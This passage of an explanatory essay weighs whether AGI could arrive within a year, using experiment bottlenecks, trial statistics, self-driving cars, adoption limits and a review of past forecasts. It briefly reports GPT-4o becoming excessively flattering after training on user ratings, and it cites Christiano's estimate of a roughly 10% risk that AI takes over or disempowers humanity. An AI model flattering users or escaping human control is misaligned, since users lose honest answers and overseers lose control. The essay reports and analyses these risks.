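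- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
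- **People.** Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do, however clever the plan.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, such as by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is even open to 1,000 years in that time, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one year. He argues that experiments have a delay that nobody can remove, and that researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn things they can't deduce.

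A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair question about the exact numbers, but someone who expects AI to remove a particular delay should be able to explain how. Nobody yet has a convincing explanation for a drug meant to prevent a disease of old age.

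Amodei's timeline starts only after "powerful AI" exists, by which he means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, so he didn't believe that slow experiments would necessarily prevent it from being built soon, although he adds in a footnote that the physical world also limits how fast an AI can learn. His essay is mainly evidence about how quickly AGI would change medicine.

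### Trials and rounds

The number of trials and the number of rounds a learner needs have very different effects on how long learning takes. A round is a set of trials that can run at the same time because none depends on another's result.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Suppose an AI needed as many trials to learn a task in the real world, and each took an hour. The trials would take about 560 years if run one after another, or about seven months if split among 1,000 sites working day and night. Using that many sites would be expensive but would fit the trials within a year.

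Now suppose that each trial lasts a year, and that nobody can design the next one without knowing how the last one turned out. A year then holds one round, whether the developer has one site or a million. The total time is roughly:

T = R × t × n/s

Here R is the number of rounds, t is how long one trial takes, n is the number of trials in each round and s is the number of sites. Adding sites reduces the total time T until every trial in a round runs at once (s = n). At that point T is R × t, and spending more on sites can't reduce it further because each trial still takes time t.

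AI can still reduce R by designing better experiments. In the earlier example, finding the one product out of 1,000 that customers want took about ten yes-or-no answers. At a month per answer, getting them one at a time would take ten months. But a company could number the products from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits, and run ten tests at the same time, one for each digit. In each test, it would offer customers every product with a 1 in that position and check whether anyone found what they wanted. A yes would mean that the right product has a 1 in that position, and a no would mean it has a 0, so the company would have the product's full number after one month.

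Real products are rarely so simple, because customers may partly like several of them, and seeing 500 at once would confuse them. But researchers can often choose between testing ideas one at a time and testing many together. Amodei notes that AI could also learn more from the first round of tests, so that the second can focus on the questions that matter.

Planning can't eliminate a round of feedback when people can't know what to ask next until they get the previous answer. For example, a negotiator can't prepare every reply to an offer that the other side hasn't thought of yet.

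### How much can intelligence shorten a project?

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If w is the share of a project spent waiting, and AI does everything else k times as fast, the new duration is:

new duration = old duration × (w + (1 − w)/k)

If 60% of a ten-year project is spent waiting for trials, the project would still take six years even if AI made all the other work instantaneous. The table also shows how long it would take if less of the ten years were spent waiting, and if AI worked 50 times as fast as people rather than infinitely fast.

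| Share of time spent waiting | With AI 50 times as fast | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.1 years | 6 years |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 3.6 months | 5 weeks |

If waiting makes up 60% of the project, an infinitely fast AI would finish it almost no sooner than a very fast one. The project could be finished within a year only if waiting made up less than 10% of it.

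The calculation assumes that AI doesn't reduce the waiting. If better design halved the number of rounds, the six years would become three. The formula also describes a single project, while a field such as biology has thousands running at once. Ten times as many good projects could produce ten times as many discoveries a year, even if no project finished sooner. Amodei relies on this when he predicts a tenfold speed-up. He believes that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, and that some, including the gene-editing method CRISPR, could have come many years earlier if more talented people had looked for them.

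More parallel projects would help AI research too. But AGI requires a single system that is good at nearly everything, rather than a large number of discoveries, so when AGI arrives depends on the slowest job that the system can't learn some other way.

### Vaccines, drugs and automated laboratories

Covid vaccines show that thinking may take up little of a medical project. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The fast design also relied on years of earlier experiments with related viruses.

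Even so, this was extraordinarily quick for a medical product. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months, and that clinical trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. Statistics supports him on the size of a trial. For a standard comparison between two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the variation between patients (the standard deviation). A trial needs about 400 patients per group for a weak drug with d = 0.2, and about 25 for a strong one with d = 0.8. If AI designed much better drugs, doctors could test them on far fewer people. They would still have to wait for the effect to appear, which takes weeks for an infection and can take years for cancer survival. Detecting rare side effects also requires large trials, however well the drug works.

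Companies that design drugs with AI already have to wait for clinical trials. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it, rentosertib. More than four years later, in mid-2025, it published results from a trial that followed 71 patients for 12 weeks. A drug needs much more evidence than that before doctors can prescribe it widely.

Automated laboratories can run far more trials than people can, and they may also shorten the gap between rounds. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 designed tests for a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds and cut the cost by 40%. People would have struggled to plan and run 6,000 tests per round by hand. But this experiment is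 close to the best case for the method, because each reaction takes only hours and gives a numerical result.

Fast automatic results can also be wrong. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misread many measurements and that the lab hadn't made any new materials. People then spent months disputing what the robots had made.

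Advice from an AI doesn't immediately turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker either. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main series of laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

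The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models of 2026. The result also reflects the beginners' manual skill more than the models' knowledge. It supports Kelly's view that a person can have all the relevant information and still fail in the lab, but an experienced technician with the same AI might have done much better.

AI has contributed to discoveries when it could use other people's experiments. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in *The New York Times*, adds that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The case is good evidence that AI can help interpret laboratory results, but it doesn't show how long the discovery would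 have taken if Claude had started without that work.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology that had to learn from use in the real world. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of about 2,850 miles, while they worked the pedals. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In October 2020, 25 years after the minivan trip, Waymo opened a small commercial service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area, with nobody at the wheel.

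The remaining few per cent was hard because it consisted of unusual situations that engineers hadn't thought of. Prospect gives this as one of the main reasons driverless cars took longer than expected. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes idle Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Engineers could easily have simulated this, but they probably wouldn't have thought to until the neighbours complained. Developers also couldn't let cars learn by crashing, which MIT Technology Review's *The technique that taught AI to play Go* (2019) identifies as the main difference from AlphaGo, so they turned to simulation.

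Waymo's cars still fail in ordinary conditions. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash*, reports that the company recalled about 4,000 of them because they had trouble with roadworks. In Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones six times. In San Francisco in May, cars drove between cones marking a closed lane seven times. Sullivan calls this failure ridiculous because construction is common. The cars all run much the same software, so the weakness exposed by these thirteen incidents was present in thousands of them, but one successful correction can also improve the whole fleet.

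Proving that a car is safe takes a lot of driving too. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated the amount in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering m miles without a death would be about e^(−pm), where p is the death rate per mile. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a person, this chance has to fall to 5%:

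m = ln(20)/p ≈ 275 million miles

Driving this distance takes about 12.5 years with 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour, and less than four months with 4,000 cars. So companies with few cars learn slowly partly because of their fleet size. But if engineers change the software substantially, some of the earlier miles no longer count as evidence, and they may need another round of driving.

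Self-driving cars are an imperfect guide to how long AI would take to learn office work. Much of the delay since 1995 came from weak computers and weak neural networks, and a modern developer starting from nothing would need much less than 25 years. A car also has to react within a fraction of a second and can kill someone with one wrong decision, whereas a lawyer's assistant can check a draft several times before anybody relies on it. Waymo's experience in one city has also helped it in the next. The company took 11 years to open in Phoenix, but it opened to the public in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta within one eight-month period in 2024 and 2025.

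### Speed limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, generalise from cases like these. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists a speed limit for each stage between a new method and its full effect on society. The last column of the table covers whether each limit could also delay AGI itself.

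| Stage | What slows it down | Could it delay AGI itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Yes |
| Building products | Abilities aren't yet reliable enough to use | Yes, if reliability comes only from use |
| Early adoption | People have to learn the product, and it has to be safe | Only by reducing feedback |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs have to change | Mostly not |

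According to the slides, AI has also finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". If that is true, slow adoption also slows the development of AGI.

A medical AI can perform much worse in real use than in tests. The software company Epic sold a tool to warn doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it on their own patients in 2021, it missed about two thirds of the cases. It had done much better in Epic's earlier tests. A doctor can find out whether to trust a new medical AI only by comparing its warnings with what happened to real patients.

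In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence. They predict that AI's effects will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they say no single model release should change anyone's mind about that.

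Slow effects alone don't count against AGI arriving within a year. Narayanan also believes that AI has to do much of its learning through deployment. If true, that would count against a one-year timeline, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

People's slowness to use new models is only weak evidence that deployment must supply feedback slowly. O'Reilly quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the period before GPT-5. On a typical day, fewer than 1% of people with free ChatGPT accounts and fewer than 7% of paying customers used its reasoning models, although these had been available for nearly a year. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason at length, so a change to the product removed much of the delay almost at once.

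François Chollet, quoted by Thompson in 2026, says that AI still can't work without supervision and can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". If he is right, current AI is well short of AGI even in fields with plenty of data. But that doesn't mean the remaining progress will take long. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from AI's gradual effects so far that it will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Someone who expects an abrupt change later would also predict slow effects at first.

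In May 2026 the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan repeated their argument about products, workflows and regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*, but they accepted that attackers are an important exception, because an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An AI developer has a similar advantage when it uses its own models for research, because it doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's signature.

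### More code, but few more releases

Software development has almost no physical delays, and AI is very good at writing code, so software should show what happens when production becomes cheap. In May 2026, Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues found that the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code. They still consider it part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

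The effect on finished software has been much smaller. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. The MIT Sloan School of Management reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

Amdahl's formula gives a rough idea of why. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by a factor of 1.3, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review one another's changes and fix what breaks. The estimate is crude because the 180% increase behind the 2.8 figure is the top of a range, and some of the extra activity may have been worthless.

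AI-written code can also make later work slower. Hao He and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code stayed more complicated, and automatic checks kept finding more possible faults in it. The researchers conclude that this extra complexity was a major reason for the later slowdown. More complicated code is also harder for people to review. The study covers older models. Those of late 2026 may write cleaner code and can do some of the reviewing themselves.

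The missing downloads may matter more than the missing releases. Developers learn what users want from how people use their programs. If AI doubles the number of programs while people's attention stays the same, each program gets half as much feedback on average, so producing programs more easily doesn't lead to faster learning. But the downloads could come later, since people need time to find new software, and tools that companies write for their own staff don't appear in the figures.

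### Where the world answers quickly

The slow cases so far mostly involve bodies, vehicles or the public. Much expert computer work involves none of these, and some of it returns results within minutes. The waits in this table are rough examples, and each row is for work in which every round needs the previous round's result.

| Work | Time until the result | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing code that has automatic tests | 5 minutes | About 105,000 |
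| Suggesting a programmer's next edit | 2 hours | About 4,400 |
| Improving an online advertisement | 1 week | 52 |
| Planning a quarter's sales | 3 months | 4 |
| Taking a lawsuit to trial | 2 years | None |

The second row comes from Cursor, which described in September 2025 how it improves the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor recorded which suggestions people accepted. Cursor needed about two hours to release a new version and collect enough data for the next step of training. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often. So deployment can supply real-world feedback many times a day if each result is quick and easy to record.

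AI developers together have over a billion users, who react to the models' work every day. No human professional has ever had access to so many cases. When one copy of a model gives bad pension advice, the developer can use the correction to train a version that serves everybody, whereas what a human adviser learns from a mistake mostly stays with her. If learning to be a good tax adviser takes a million varied cases, a developer could in principle collect them within days.

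Users' immediate feedback often lacks the information a developer needs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A client can rate a lawyer's letter within a minute, but may learn only a year later that it lost her the case. Developers often never hear about that result, because the client has no reason to report it or her conversation is confidential.

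Some computer work gives slow feedback even though nothing physical happens. A fund manager's results mix skill with luck, and investors measure skill by the information ratio, which is a fund's average yearly gain over the market divided by how much that gain varies. The usual test for whether the gain is real is:

t = information ratio × √years

Statisticians usually want a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager with a good information ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years to reach. A thousand copies of an AI could get there sooner if each made a different kind of investment and their results didn't rise and fall together, but copies of one model would probably make similar choices. Human managers have the same difficulty, so an AI could still match them, but its developer couldn't quickly tell whether a change to the model had made it a better investor.

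AI can become very good at influencing people in short conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests, so this doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it does show that AI can surpass experts in a skill that depends entirely on how people react. A chat lasts minutes and a donation follows at once, so feedback comes much faster than in an election campaign, which lasts months.

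In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan named three things that would count against his view: strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, truly convincing simulations, and any real-world ability that a developer had built mostly in a laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. He also said he would substantially change his views if AI companies began to trust AI with broad responsibilities, such as leading teams and spending large sums.

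By December 2026 some of this evidence had appeared. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently, though games aren't open-ended work. Anthropic says its models lead about a quarter of its AI research, but METR found that they sped it up mainly by assisting people. AI agents have also acted effectively on live computer systems that nobody had prepared them for. None of this shows that an AI trained in a datacentre can work reliably as a lawyer, and the low scores on SemiAnalysis's professional tasks suggest that such a system was still some way off.

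In the same conversation, Cotra suggested a way to reconcile the two views. Ten million attempts at various video games might prepare an AI well enough that it would need only 10,000 long real-world examples to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. A developer could collect 10,000 examples from 10,000 clients at the same time. If each took three months and one round was enough, the AI could learn the job in three months. If it had to see how those cases ended before trying a new approach, a year would allow only four rounds.

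There would be even less time to reach AGI by the end of 2027. In the extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, AI takes over AI research in July or September of that year. If it found a much better learning method only after that, it would have at most three to five months to practise outside the datacentre. That could be enough for customer service, bookkeeping or advertising, where results arrive within days or weeks. For trial law or long-term investment, the AI would have to learn almost everything from records of cases people had already finished.

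## How have one-year forecasts fared, and what do forecasters say now?

Lifland and colleagues published that extrapolation on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

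### How the November forecast works

The forecast starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

They then use several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive.

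| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on a capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
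| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can keep the loop accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's full model, using only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes their estimates conservative in one respect. But most of the methods rely on data reported by Anthropic and its staff, so a single error there could shift several of the dates together.

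The staff estimates are particularly doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the newer AI, far less than the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. His comparison is a little unfair because the OpenAI figure leaves out the speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, but that speedup can't plausibly explain most of the difference.

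The February date comes from a model that simulates many futures under different assumptions. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and took the median SAR date. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. So the February date depends on futures they had recently considered very unlikely. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

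The forecasters' model gave a 4% chance to what seems to have happened, so either the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or something unlikely happened. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The measurement could also be too high. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times, and 80% of that on the same scale is only about 1.2. That result would have surprised the forecasters much less and given them much less reason to change their dates.

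### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median had moved to 2028, although the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median if they also give some weight to dates decades away.

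In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had, mainly because the team expected less help from AI before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that events were "going somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own prediction was now "around 2030". The project then moved its dates earlier during 2026. The table gives median dates for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than a SAR.

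| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from measurements showing that the length of coding task AI could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. It also reflected Kokotajlo's judgement of what an Automated Coder would need to do. He had previously thought it would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he and his colleagues explain that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

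In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method. Let u be how many times faster AI makes programmers, and suppose that the gain, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need u = 20:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the same calculation would give November 2027. Nobody has measured any of the three inputs well.

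The forecasters were open about their uncertainty. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Yet by 10 November he thought a SAR, the harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Such a large change in under three months makes sense only if METR's report was very strong evidence or the August forecast had badly underrated the evidence that was already public.

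Redwood Research's forecasts moved in a similar way. After GPT-5 came out, its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended the trend at the time and put reliable month-long tasks about four years away. A few months later, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that Opus 4.5 had performed well above expectations and that Opus 4.6 had exceeded them again. Changing a forecast when new models are better or worse than expected is sensible, but these forecasts move by years after a few months of results, so slow progress in spring 2027 could move them back again.

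### Deadlines that passed

Elon Musk made the best-known short-term forecast that failed. In March 2024 he wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." A month later he told the investor Nicolai Tangen that AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive "probably next year, within two years". The first deadline passed at the end of 2025 and the second in April 2026.

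AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's prediction for 2025 as missed. By September 2026, the site had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other three misses were predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

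*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and reached a very different verdict. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The two verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true late as a miss, while Todd asks how late it was. For example, Dario Amodei says his prediction about code came true at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and Mowshowitz replies that it was still clearly wrong (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

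If Todd's ratio also held for AGI, AGI forecast to arrive in one year would take one to three years. But the ratio comes from near-term abilities, many of them in coding, and progress there may be a poor guide to how long progress in law or management will take.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected what Amodei calls "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all but calls this one unlikely.

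Missed deadlines are better evidence about the people who set them than about AI. Someone who predicts every year that AGI will arrive within a year will be wrong every time until it does, so their record would look just as bad one year before AGI as twenty years before. Musk's misses are a good reason to give little weight to his next deadline, but a weak reason to reject a forecast by someone else who explains their reasoning.

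The misses don't provide a useful base rate either, because the result depends almost entirely on when the counting starts. Under a simple rule of Laplace's, something that hasn't happened in n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. That gives AGI a chance of about 1.4% in the next year if we count the 70 years since the first conference on artificial intelligence, in 1956, and 20% if we count only the three years since OpenAI released GPT-4.

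Cautious forecasters have made large mistakes too. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. AI achieved it in July 2025. Williams also says that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years has held up surprisingly well. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

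These errors are a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, though it's hard to know by how much. Most benchmarks test work that is easy to check, so someone who expects AI to learn other work much more slowly could still accept the experts' dates for AGI.

### Forecasts since METR's report

The most alarming recent warning comes from Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking for himself. In an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said there was "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" of AI taking over or disempowering humanity, which he put at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

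The 10% and one-in-three estimates assume different conditions. The 10% allows for the possibility that companies take precautions, and Christiano thinks the risk would be significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed. By his figures, superintelligence within a year is less likely than not even at full speed.

Christiano used to expect a much longer wait. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, an enormous structure that captures a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying he changed his mind because of two recent developments, AI's results in mathematics and computer science research and METR's report. In a public lecture that month, Christiano asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as mathematics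 had in October. He granted that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a SAR in 2027 is below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. METR's report changed his view only slightly because he had expected roughly those findings.

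Patel said again on 24 November that he expects superintelligence by 2030, though The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a definition of superintelligence that is close to that of a TED-AI.

On Patel's podcast on 27 November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, compared their views. Kokotajlo thought AI was "slightly more likely than not" to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone would set off a very large acceleration within three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that even Erdil's was high enough to require a serious plan.

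Ramez Naam is more sceptical of the trends behind the short forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in that work than on benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

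The two largest groups of forecasters gave their answers before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had separate questions in July about "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, an AI must pass a few tests of language, mathematics and video games. The tests for the general system are much harder and include directing a robot to assemble a model car.

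| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | After METR's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown | Yes |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year, without a slowdown | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
| Patel | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Yes |
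| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Yes |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | No |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | No |

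The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall forecast is later than those dates suggest. Their median probability of AGI this century was 80%, which makes their probability of AGI by 2050 roughly 40%.

Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts, but not the gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project. A TED-AI has to beat top experts, a higher standard than beating 90% of professionals, yet the AI Futures Project expects it about two decades sooner. The panel hadn't seen the summer and autumn results, and some members would probably choose earlier dates now. But they can learn little from METR's report about how soon automated research would produce a good lawyer or manager.

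### Multiplying the steps

A forecast for the end of 2027 combines several uncertain steps. One simple version multiplies three probabilities:

P = A × B × C

A is the chance that AI has automated AI research by mid-2027. B is the chance that, if so, AI becomes competent at nearly all other intellectual work within the next six months. C is the chance that no long pause interrupts this. The table keeps A at 30% and C at 80%, purely for illustration, and changes only B, which depends most on whether AI has to learn from the real world.

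| B: wider competence within six months | P: AGI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 100% | 24% |

Two people who agree about automated research and pauses could still give answers as far apart as 2% and 18%. Better evidence about automated research would not bring them much closer. If A doubled to 60%, someone who thinks B is 10% would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at only about 5%.

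Tadepalli makes this objection to how people have reacted to METR's report. Those who expect a long wait for AGI often accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that it could then get the data it needs in other fields. METR studied only research at Anthropic, so he thinks the report gave them no reason to change their minds about whether AI could get that data.

The AI Futures Project must think that step is fairly quick. Lifland and colleagues say only that a SAR is "likely" in 2027. If that means about 70%, their 35–65% for a TED-AI implies a 50–90% chance that a TED-AI would follow a SAR before the year ends. Kokotajlo told Patel that once progress accelerates, weaknesses such as needing too much data "will melt away relatively quickly". Christiano also thinks an AI trained entirely in a datacentre could be too capable for people to compete with or control. They may be right,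 but they are making predictions about systems that don't exist yet, whereas METR could measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

The formula leaves out some routes to AGI. Researchers might build it before AI automates their own jobs, or automation might come in September and AGI by December. Including these routes would raise the totals somewhat. B should also be higher for AGI than for a TED-AI, because a TED-AI is a harder standard.

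The three steps are also not independent. If AI could fully automate research by mid-2027, it would probably have become better at judging work that is hard to check, which would help it in other professions. But such rapid progress would alarm governments and companies, making a long pause more likely.

### Pauses and the calendar

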